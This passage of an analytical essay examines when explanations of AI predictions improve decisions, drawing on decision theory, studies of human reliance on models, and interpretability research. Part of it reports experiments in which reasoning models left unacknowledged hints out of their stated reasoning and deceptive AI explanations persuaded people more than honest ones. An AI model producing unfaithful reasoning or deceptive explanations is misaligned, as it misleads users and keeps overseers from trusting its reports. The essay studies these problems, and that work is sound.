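Without data, the best policy is to order no biopsies, which scores 0.5. An agent who can see the X-rays orders a biopsy for everyone with a shadow and scores (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. Seeing the X-rays therefore raises the score by 0.1 per patient.

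This figure depends on ε. If doing nothing scored only 0.05, the agent would order a biopsy even for patients without a shadow, since 10% of them are ill, and the X-rays would be worth nothing. According to *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), information has decision value only if it makes another action better than the one the agent would otherwise have taken. Learning that a patient with a shadow has a 90% rather than a 70% chance of being ill would be worth nothing here, because the agent would order the biopsy anyway. The right ε may also be unclear, for instance because doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold and reporting the lowest value.

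Free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected score, because the agent can ignore it. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

The commonest explanation methods take a patient's features and the model's prediction and calculate an explanation from them, such as a heatmap over the X-ray. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that an explanation of this kind adds nothing for an ideal agent who has both:

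R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's idea of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, without further access to the state. If a nurse reads an X-ray report to a doctor over a crackling phone line, what the doctor hears is a garbling of the report, and it cannot reveal more about the patient's illness than the report does. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, discusses a ranking on which one source of data is more informative than another if, whatever the decision, people can achieve with the first any result they can achieve with the second. This is true exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the proof to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

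An agent who has the features and the prediction could run the explanation method and produce the explanation. The features, prediction and explanation together are therefore a garbling of the features and prediction, so adding the explanation cannot raise the best score. It cannot lower the score either, since the agent could ignore the explanation. In the example, a heatmap might highlight the shadow in each of the 50 X-rays that have one. The heatmap doesn't change the fact that 35 of those 50 patients are ill, so the best score is still 0.6.

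The same reasoning covers methods that use random sampling, as long as the random numbers are unrelated to the disease. Whether the explanation is faithful also makes no difference to this agent, who gains nothing from either an accurate heatmap or one that highlights patches at random.

Guo and colleagues point out that the prediction is also a garbling of the features, so an ideal agent who has the X-ray gains nothing from the model's risk score. If Proposition 1 proved that explanations are useless, it would therefore prove that predictions are useless too. Hospitals buy diagnostic models because doctors are not ideal agents, and this may also justify giving doctors explanations.

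### What a fallible doctor can gain

A doctor who ignores the model and overlooks half the shadows orders biopsies for 25 patients, who score 0.7 on average. The other 75 patients score 0.5 each. The doctor's average is (0.25 × 0.7) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.55. An explanation that points out every shadow would raise the average to 0.6, so the explanation is worth 0.05 to this doctor.

If the model recommends a biopsy for exactly the patients with a shadow, the doctor could gain the same 0.05 by following its recommendations. The explanation helps here only because the doctor does not use the prediction. Doctors sometimes have a good reason not to follow a model, since examining the patient may have given them information that the model lacks. An explanation that points to the shadow lets them weigh the shadow with what they already know.

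Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent that explanations can help. A "misinformed" agent gets a degraded version of the data, like the doctor who overlooks shadows. A "misoptimizing" agent has the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action, perhaps from lack of time. This agent can judge whether the prediction is likely to be right by comparing the features an explanation highlights with its own idea of what matters.

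Both reasoners need some prior knowledge. Someone with no idea whether shadows are a sign of disease learns nothing about the patient from a heatmap that highlights one. This "uninformed" agent needs to be told something directly about the patient's condition, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that people often don't count such uncertainty estimates as part of explainable AI.

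The framework has three measures of an explanation's value. In the table, H stands for the decisions doctors make on their own. The last row assumes the explanation makes doctors notice only half of the shadows they would otherwise miss.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal agent with the features and one without any data: R(X) − R(∅) | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
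| Human-complementary | An ideal agent with the doctors' decisions and the features, and one with only the decisions: R(H, X) − R(H) | 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the explanation and without it | 0.575 − 0.55 = 0.025 |

Researchers can calculate the theoretic and human-complementary values before they show an explanation to anyone. If either is small, they have little reason to pay for an experiment. Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment, preferably a randomised one in which only some doctors see the explanation. Guo and colleagues also use the three measures to reinterpret earlier experiments on people.

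Only the behavioural value can be negative. Suppose the explanation reveals every missed shadow but also highlights harmless patches in 15 patients without a shadow, and the doctor orders biopsies for them. Each of these biopsies lowers that patient's expected score by 0.4, so together they lower the average over 100 patients by 0.06. The explanation then does slightly more harm than good. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. A doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone would score 0.4, which is less than an ideal agent would score with no data. An explanation that raised the doctor's score to 0.6 would have a behavioural value of 0.2.

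The name "theoretic value" is slightly misleading, because R(X) − R(∅) does not depend on the explanation. A random heatmap has the same theoretic value as an accurate one. The measure shows how much someone could gain by making full use of the patient's data, so it is a good test of whether a task is worth studying, but not of whether an explanation is good.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, an estate agent estimates the price of a house from the year it was built, the number of bedrooms and the building material, along with a model's score for its condition. For an ideal agent, knowing the three features reduces the average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the ideal agent already has human estimates of the price, the features reduce the error by only 9 points, because people had already taken much of this information into account. This leaves less for an explanation to help people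 extract. The measure of what the features add is closely related to one in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which can also show how much human decisions add to an AI's predictions.

### What the ideal agent has to know

Proposition 1 assumes that the agent has every feature that the explanation draws on, can think without time or effort, and knows the true joint distribution of signals and states. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) accepts that assumptions like these are false of people, but defends the ideal agent as an upper bound. Researchers rarely know how limited a particular person's information or reasoning is, but they can work out what the best possible agent would score. This is a good defence of R as a benchmark, but it does not show that explanations would still be worthless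 to a perfect reasoner who lacked some of the data.

A doctor often has less information than the model uses. Suppose a model flags 50 patients, partly because of a blood test whose result the doctor never receives. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal test, 22 are ill. Of the 25 with a normal test, 10 are ill. Without an explanation, the doctor knows only that 64% of flagged patients are ill, so they order a biopsy for everyone and score an average of 0.64. If the explanation includes the test result, the doctor can order biopsies only for the patients with an abnormal test. Those biopsies average 0.88 and the patients without one score 0.5, which raises the overall average to 0.69. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore gain 0.05 per flagged patient from the explanation. The hospital could achieve the same gain by sending the doctor the test results.

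The assumption that thinking takes no effort is also stronger than it looks. A doctor may know how a disease changes tissue, and how a scanner turns tissue into an image, but be unable to work out how likely this exact image is if the patient is ill. Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that this problem is hard for computers too. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the best action after every signal, for every process that might have produced it, unless one action is best in all states. The result applies to the biopsy decision because a biopsy is best only if the patient is ill.

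An approximate answer is not necessarily easier to compute. Never ordering a biopsy guarantees at least half of the best possible expected score, since it always scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1. If a needless biopsy scores slightly above zero, as Liu's proof requires, guaranteeing more than half after every signal is also intractable. These results concern the worst case, and diagnosing disease from X-rays may be far easier. Liu also shows that if the number of possible signals is limited, an algorithm can get close to the best average score by sampling. Still, the worst-case results mean that explanations might help a machine for the same reason they help people, by reducing how much it has to calculate.

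Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about information in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to its input. This holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, but one with limited power may learn a lot from the result. For example, the product of two prime numbers determines both of them, yet someone who has only a very large product may never find them. Similarly, an X-ray and a complete copy of a network may determine which features produced the score, but a doctor with ten minutes can learn this only from an explanation.

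But not every calculation produces something a limited observer can use. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three very similar programs that each repeatedly update a row of cells by a simple rule. One program's output was easy to predict, another's looked random, and the third produced complex patterns that the models could partly learn. Their measure of learnable structure also does not depend on any particular task, so a high value would not show that an explanation improves decisions.

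Knowing the true joint distribution may be the most demanding assumption, and it is a problem even for researchers who want to calculate R. Because every X-ray is different, researchers may have only one patient for each, and an ideal agent who learned from their data would then appear to know every answer with certainty. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar X-rays and check that the agent does about as well on cases they held back. Their estimate applies only to patients like those in their data.

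### When nobody knows which rule the model follows

Suppose a shadow model and a mark model, like the two compared earlier, are each right 95% of the time at the hospital that tested them. At a new hospital, the shadow model is still right 95% of the time, but the mark model is right only 50% of the time because of distribution shift. Doctors there are right 80% of the time without help. They know that their scanners leave no mark, but they don't know which model they have and consider each equally likely.

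If they always follow the model, they can expect to be right (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 72.5% of the time, so they do better to ignore it and score 80%. If they learn the model's rule before choosing, they can follow the shadow model and ignore the mark model, which gives (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 87.5%, or 7.5 percentage points more than always ignoring the model.

The whole gain comes from discovering that the model is good. Learning that it relies on the mark changes nothing, because the doctors were going to ignore the model anyway. If the odds were different and they started out confident in the model, the whole gain would come from learning that it relies on the mark, because they would otherwise have followed it.

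| Chance that it is the shadow model | Best score without knowing the rule | Best score knowing the rule | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% (ignore the model) | 83.75% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 80% (ignore the model) | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| Two in three | 80% (either choice) | 90% | 10 |
| 90% | 90.5% (follow the model) | 93.5% | 3 |
| 100% | 95% (follow the model) | 95% | 0 |

The rule helps the doctors most when they are undecided whether to follow the model, and it doesn't help at all when they are certain which model they have.

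Even if these doctors make no mistakes in reasoning, Proposition 1 doesn't apply to them, because they cannot produce the explanation from the features and the prediction. Both models may have labelled the same patient at the first hospital ill, one because of the shadow and the other because of the mark. An explanation therefore gives information about which model made the prediction, which an agent who doesn't know the rule cannot get from a single X-ray and prediction.

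One of Guo and colleagues' tasks has this structure. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then picked one at random for each test. An analyst reads a prompt, the model's output and descriptions of patterns in its internal activity, then has to say which model was picked. The state here is a fact about the model, so the descriptions can help even if both models would have written the same text.

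Doctors could also find out which model they have by testing it. Suppose the new hospital tries the model on ten patients whose diagnosis it already knows, and follows it afterward only if it gets at least nine right. The shadow model passes this test about 91% of the time and the mark model about 1% of the time. The doctors can then expect to score about 86.7%, less than a percentage point below what they would score by learning the rule. Testing can therefore almost entirely replace an explanation for choosing between these two models. An explanation has a clearer advantage if the right diagnosis takes months to find out, or if the model fails only on a rare type of patient that a sample of ten would probably not include.

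Learning a model's rule also takes more than looking at a heatmap. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves, including whether it relies on an irrelevant feature like the scanner mark. Trying the model on many inputs can work better once people have specified what they want to know. The 7.5 points are thus the value of knowing the rule, and an explanation that leaves doctors guessing about it would be worth less.

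The value of a simplified account of a model depends on what people need it for. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, consider a decision-maker who can't understand the true model and receives a simpler one instead. One of their examples is a regulator deciding where self-driving cars may operate. Under certain conditions, if the regulator cares only about the model's average output, a simple formula fitted to the model's behaviour by ordinary least squares is as good as understanding the model itself, because the formula preserves that average. But the regulator could just ask for the average, so the result mainly shows that this decision requires very little understanding.

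If the regulator cares about the worst case, Yang and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind is no better than having none. A simple formula contains a limited number of facts about the car's behaviour, and leaves open what the car will do in some combination of rain, traffic and faded lane markings. The result about averages also holds only if the formula is fitted to the mix of conditions the regulator cares about. A formula that describes a biopsy model's behaviour at one hospital may therefore not help doctors at another.

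### What a score for decisions leaves out

Proposition 1 applies to a perfect reasoner, so an explanation calculated from the physician's evidence can't improve that reasoner's decision. The two-hospital example shows, however, that even a flawless reasoner can learn something new about the model from an explanation, so explanations can do more than make up for lapses of attention or logic. The doctors benefit by learning something, so this is still a psychological effect in the broad sense that includes changes in knowledge. But a program choosing between the models could use the same information without any human reader.

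The proposition also doesn't cover what the patient gains. Guo and colleagues can represent a patient or a loan applicant as a separate decision-maker, with different information and options. In their loan example, the applicant chooses how to change the application, and scores better the closer the model's new output comes to the desired one. An applicant who doesn't know how the bank's model works may gain a lot from an explanation that would be useless to the bank.

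A score can also leave out something the decision-maker cares about. A reader of Hullman's article imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse as measured by her later regret, but she may have good reasons to care about other things too. Hullman agreed that an account of explanation should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. Guo and colleagues also accept that their approach may not suit some decisions, such as whether to invest in a start-up whose success would have little precedent in past data.

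Final value is harder to fit into this framework. Utility depends only on the action and the state, so both hospitals in the equal outcomes case get the same score, and the explanation's value is zero by definition. Good's theorem about free information has a similar limitation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem is false as stated and examines what its proof presupposes. For example, the proof assumes that utility depends only on acts and states, so it leaves out the wishes of a patient who would rather not know a prognosis even if it would help them choose a treatment.

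Someone who thinks explanations have final value could change the utility function, for instance by adding 0.1 to the score whenever a patient receives one. An explanation would then be worth 0.1 even if the doctor were a perfect reasoner. But the 0.1 would be an assumption rather than a result of the calculation, and leaving it out is an assumption too. Guo and colleagues have good reason to ask researchers who call an explanation useful to name a decision it improves. Their claim that explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve decisions is a premise of the framework, and Proposition 1 does not independently support it.

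## How explanations affect the people who read them

A perfect reasoner who already has the patient's data gains nothing from an explanation calculated from that data. The usual argument for explanations therefore depends on how they affect ordinary people. An explanation can improve readers' judgement, so that they follow more of a model's correct predictions and reject more of its wrong ones. It can change their reliance, which is how often they follow the model, whether or not the model is right. It can also make them feel that they understand the model, or make them more satisfied with it. Researchers measure judgement and reliance by recording people's decisions, and they measure these feelings mostly with questionnaires.

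Better judgement and greater reliance are easy to confuse, because either can raise accuracy. Suppose a physician chooses between two options after seeing a model's prediction. Let p be the model's accuracy, c the share of its correct predictions that the physician follows, and w the share of its wrong predictions that the physician follows. The physician's accuracy is then

p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

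| What the physician sees | c | w | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction alone | 75% | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |
| An explanation that only increases reliance | 90% | 65% | 79% | 62.5% |
| An explanation that improves judgement | 80% | 30% | 78% | 75% |

At a hospital where the model works well, an explanation that only increases reliance on it seems about as useful as one that improves judgement. If the model gets worse after a change of scanners, only the explanation that improves judgement still helps, and it helps more than before.

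### Accuracy with and without explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly call 370 studies. Each effect size is a difference in performance, measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 usually considered small and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

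People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.62 in the 142 comparisons where the AI gave an explanation and by 0.65 in the 228 where it did not, which is not a significant difference. The two groups of comparisons come from different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so they can't show the effect of adding an explanation to a particular task.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps people make more accurate decisions in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Their 300 participants judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a simple rule that explained the prediction. On the income task, predictions improved accuracy, but adding the rule brought no significant further gain. On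 the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule helped. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw explanations.

Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when people are bad at a task without them. They reanalysed an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without explanations, participants' decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal agent could have extracted from the text. Heatmaps highlighting the words most important to the model raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. In another experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 percentage points, because the explanations contained almost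 nothing people had not already worked out.

The hotel experiment also included heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 0.07. The 95% confidence intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap (0.07 to 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.10), so the real ones may not have been any better. Because random highlighting contains no information about which words matter, much of the benefit of the real heatmaps may have come from something else, such as participants reading more carefully or following an accurate model more often.

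In a more recent meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The result may also not apply to heatmaps, which only describe the model, whereas a chatbot's explanation often adds facts about the problem.

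### Why an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions

Buijsman argues that the accuracy-first view's own standard gives its defenders a reason to want explanations:

1. On an outcome-based standard, what matters is how often the final decision is right.
2. In serious cases, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the model's output.
3. People often follow an opaque model when it is wrong, or ignore it when it is right.
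4. Explanations would help people tell when to follow the model.

*Conclusion:* Even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want explanations.

Premise 3 has good support. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged hotel reviews, saw the answers of a model that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their own answers. Although they earned extra money for correct answers, they were right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the model. When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

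Other people trust a model too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and spent less time on the task. Telling people how accurate a model is may not solve the problem. In a study by Yin and colleagues, participants who thought a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, but those who thought it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

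A hospital that puts accuracy first could respond by letting the model decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that show when this would help. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, so adding people made the AI's results worse. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together reached 90%. Buijsman's argument is therefore strongest where people have information the model lacks, or where the law requires a person to decide.

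### Explanations that people can check

Premise 4 is harder to establish. The best evidence for it comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong) only if it makes checking much easier.

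Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted in the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Among 340 participants, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. Accuracy also improved in the largest mazes. Participants who instead got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace themselves, over-relied more than those who saw it highlighted. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people tried it.

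Buijsman cites two further studies. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. De Jong and colleagues (2025) designed explanations to make a particular task's answers easier to check, and these explanations reduced over-reliance and improved performance.

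The maze study supports a narrower claim than premise 4. A path through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it can see whether it reaches the exit. A physician can't use a heatmap over an X-ray to check whether the patient is ill in the same way. The study also involved no AI. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so participants benefited from evidence about the maze rather than from information about how an AI had reached its suggestions.

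Explanations that are harder to check can lead people to rely more on a model when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults had a high income. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three groups also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style significantly changed participants' accuracy. Participants who read neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only its predictions, and much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong. About 30% of participants who saw predictions alone or read neutral explanations beat the model, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive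 ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Buijsman accepts that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions. He points out that participants in these studies also don't get better at predicting what the model will do. He concludes that the methods have failed to produce understanding, so we can learn little from the experiments about what understanding would achieve. This is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for premise 4 comes mostly from specially designed tasks. Buijsman adds that people give each other reasons in serious matters, and probably wouldn't bother if this didn't improve their decisions. That is some evidence that explanations between people help, since people can question one another, but weaker evidence that explanations from a machine do.

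Another part of his outcome-based argument does not depend on the person making the decision. Institutions improve over time by finding out why they made mistakes, and an opaque model makes this harder. Developers can sometimes guess the cause from the pattern of errors, as with the Tesla software that mistook the moon for a traffic light, but other faults are more subtle. Knowing the cause helps only if developers can fix it, and often all they can do is retrain the model on different data. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system gives better results despite these problems, people who care only about outcomes have no argument against it.

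### Empty explanations

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. When the researcher had twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they were given that empty reason or none, while 42% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. People seem to have responded to the form of an explanation when the request was small and to its content when the request was larger.

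Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food with either no explanation, a real explanation, or a "placebic" explanation that contained no information. People who got placebic explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones. Each group had around ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

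Later results are mixed. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) calls explanations written by language models "Trust Heuristics Rather Than Decision Aids", meaning that people treat them as a sign that they can trust the model. The random heatmaps in the hotel experiment also suggest that an explanation's content may matter less than its presence. However, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in over-reliance between people given the laborious written directions and people given no explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation always increased trust, the written directions should have increased over-reliance.

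The form of an explanation doesn't always fool readers, but their trust is poor evidence that the explanation is informative. If a hospital added heatmaps to a model and a survey found that its physicians then trusted the model more, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the heatmaps were real or random.

### The feeling of understanding

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots. People seem to mistake familiarity with a device, or the ability to see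 its parts, for knowledge of how the parts work together.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because ordinary biases such as overconfidence and hindsight bias can produce it. Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome think they would have predicted it. A physician who reads that a model flagged a patient because of a faint shadow may feel that the shadow was obvious all along, whether or not it affected the model's score.

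This criticism applies to the feeling of understanding, not to understanding itself. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measured both in people who used explanation tools, including one they could talk to. Their sense of understanding and their trust partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. More trusting participants followed the AI more and were worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Participants who did better on a test of which features the model used also made better decisions with the model's help.

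Understanding a model better or liking its explanations doesn't always change what people decide. Marusich and colleagues cite work by David Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn feature scores and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in about nine out of ten cases. Stories based on feature scores also made people much better at answering questions about the model's reasoning. Yet people agreed with the model's decisions no more often than before. Agreement was a matter of opinion in that study, so the result does not show whether decisions improved. It does show why a satisfaction questionnaire cannot replace a test of understanding or a record of decisions.

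### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the output. In 2020 the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg warned language model researchers not to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They advised against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people do not know what happened inside the model.

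Language models make this problem worse, since they can write a plausible explanation of almost anything. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be faithful.

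Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, traced the calculations inside an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the answer's rough size, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. That explanation is unfaithful to the model's calculations, but it is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95.

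Written reasoning can be more informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that needing the intermediate steps makes it harder for the model to leave out of its reasoning what led to the answer. All of these models are now old, and the percentages may differ for current ones. But the experiments show that a stated reason can be convincing, and even support a correct answer, without being the reason the model gave that answer.

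### The argument from convincing false explanations

If people can find a false explanation as convincing as a true one, this makes trouble for anyone who thinks that explanations matter only because of what they do to their readers:

1. An explanation is valuable only because of its psychological effects.
2. A false explanation can have the same psychological effects as a true one.
3. If two things have the same effects, and only their effects give them value, they are equally valuable.

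*Conclusion:* A convincing false explanation can be as valuable as a true one.

Most people would find this conclusion hard to accept. If a bank told an applicant that it rejected them because of their income, when the real reason was their postcode, the applicant would have cause to complain even if the explanation satisfied them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and premise 3 is difficult to deny.

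Experimental evidence supports premise 2, at least in the short term. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and about half the participants also saw explanations. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did.

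These explanations were about the headlines, not about why the AI labelled them as it did. They may also have changed ratings more because they contradicted what people already thought, which left more room for change. For false headlines, readers were less persuaded when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its label. Still, premise 2 requires only that some false explanations work as well as true ones, and the experiment makes that very likely.

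Premise 2 is less secure if psychological effects include changes in knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so a false explanation cannot give its reader the knowledge that a true one would. Someone could therefore accept premise 1, count knowledge among the effects that matter, and reject the conclusion. But the value of an explanation then depends on whether the reader's belief matches the facts, as well as on how the reader thinks, feels and acts. The argument still works against anyone who counts only effects that would be the same whether or not the explanation was true.

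The most natural reply is that truth matters because false explanations tend to cause trouble later, even if they do no harm at first. If a false explanation convinced the doctors at the new hospital that the mark model relied on the shadow, they would follow the model, and their accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%. An applicant who wrongly believes that income was the problem may spend a year earning more and get rejected again. On this view, true and false explanations rarely have the same effects overall.

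The reply explains well why banks and hospitals should generally tell the truth. It is less convincing when a false explanation also has better long-run effects. Suppose 100 patients must choose, as the conference attendees did, between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk. An accurate but difficult explanation of the robot persuades 60 to choose it, and a simple false one persuades 90. About 7.2 patients would die with the accurate explanation (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.15), and about 3.3 with the false one. If nobody ever found out, someone who valued truth only for its effects would have to prefer the false explanation.

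They could answer that a hospital can never be sure of keeping such a secret, and that a hospital willing to lie about robots would soon lie about other things. These are good reasons for a rule against lying, but they count against this lie only because it might be discovered or lead to other lies. Many people would say that the hospital has wronged its patients even if neither happens.

That reaction may be about lying rather than about explanations. Suppose instead that the hospital gives the false explanation because its engineers made an honest mistake. The patients make the same choices, have the same operations and feel as well informed as patients given a true explanation, and nobody ever discovers the error. If they still lack something that a true explanation would have given them, its truth has value beyond its effects on what they feel and do. Defenders of the long-run view can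 reply that people only think these patients lack something because false explanations have often caused trouble. More experiments on readers could not settle this disagreement, because both groups of patients would give the same answers to every question about their choices and feelings.

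## Explanations that no person reads

An explanation can be useful even if no person reads it. Suppose a hospital's software stores a technical description of how the biopsy model normally arrives at a high score. For each new X-ray, the software compares the model's calculations with this description and holds back any score that the model reached in another way, such as by relying on a mark left by an old scanner. Physicians don't have to read the description, which might consist of billions of numbers that none of them could follow.

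Nobody can do this yet for a large network. One of the most ambitious attempts comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against human intentions. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the plan. The explanation would be in a formal language, and could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to calculate how the network behaves.

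ARC mainly wants to estimate the probability of rare disasters. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often a disaster occurs. Suppose an AI system's action is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, and each holds for one action in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and testers would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it by sampling. If they knew the conditions were independent, they could estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs. This knowledge is equally helpful whether a person or a program uses it.

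### Dropping the requirement that people understand

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually look for explanations that people can follow. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. The bar must be at least as high, because every explanation people can understand is also an explanation. How much higher it is depends on what networks are like inside.

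ARC's example is GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Explaining why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output might also take up to 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read that many, but a computer might find them by improving the explanation a little each time training improved the model.

This won't work if explanations are much larger than what they explain, and ARC concedes that some are. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to rules that fit into about 200 bits, yet a regularity in the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance, so a computer searching at random should find it too. This is plausible for the Game of Life, but ARC has no proof that it holds for neural networks.

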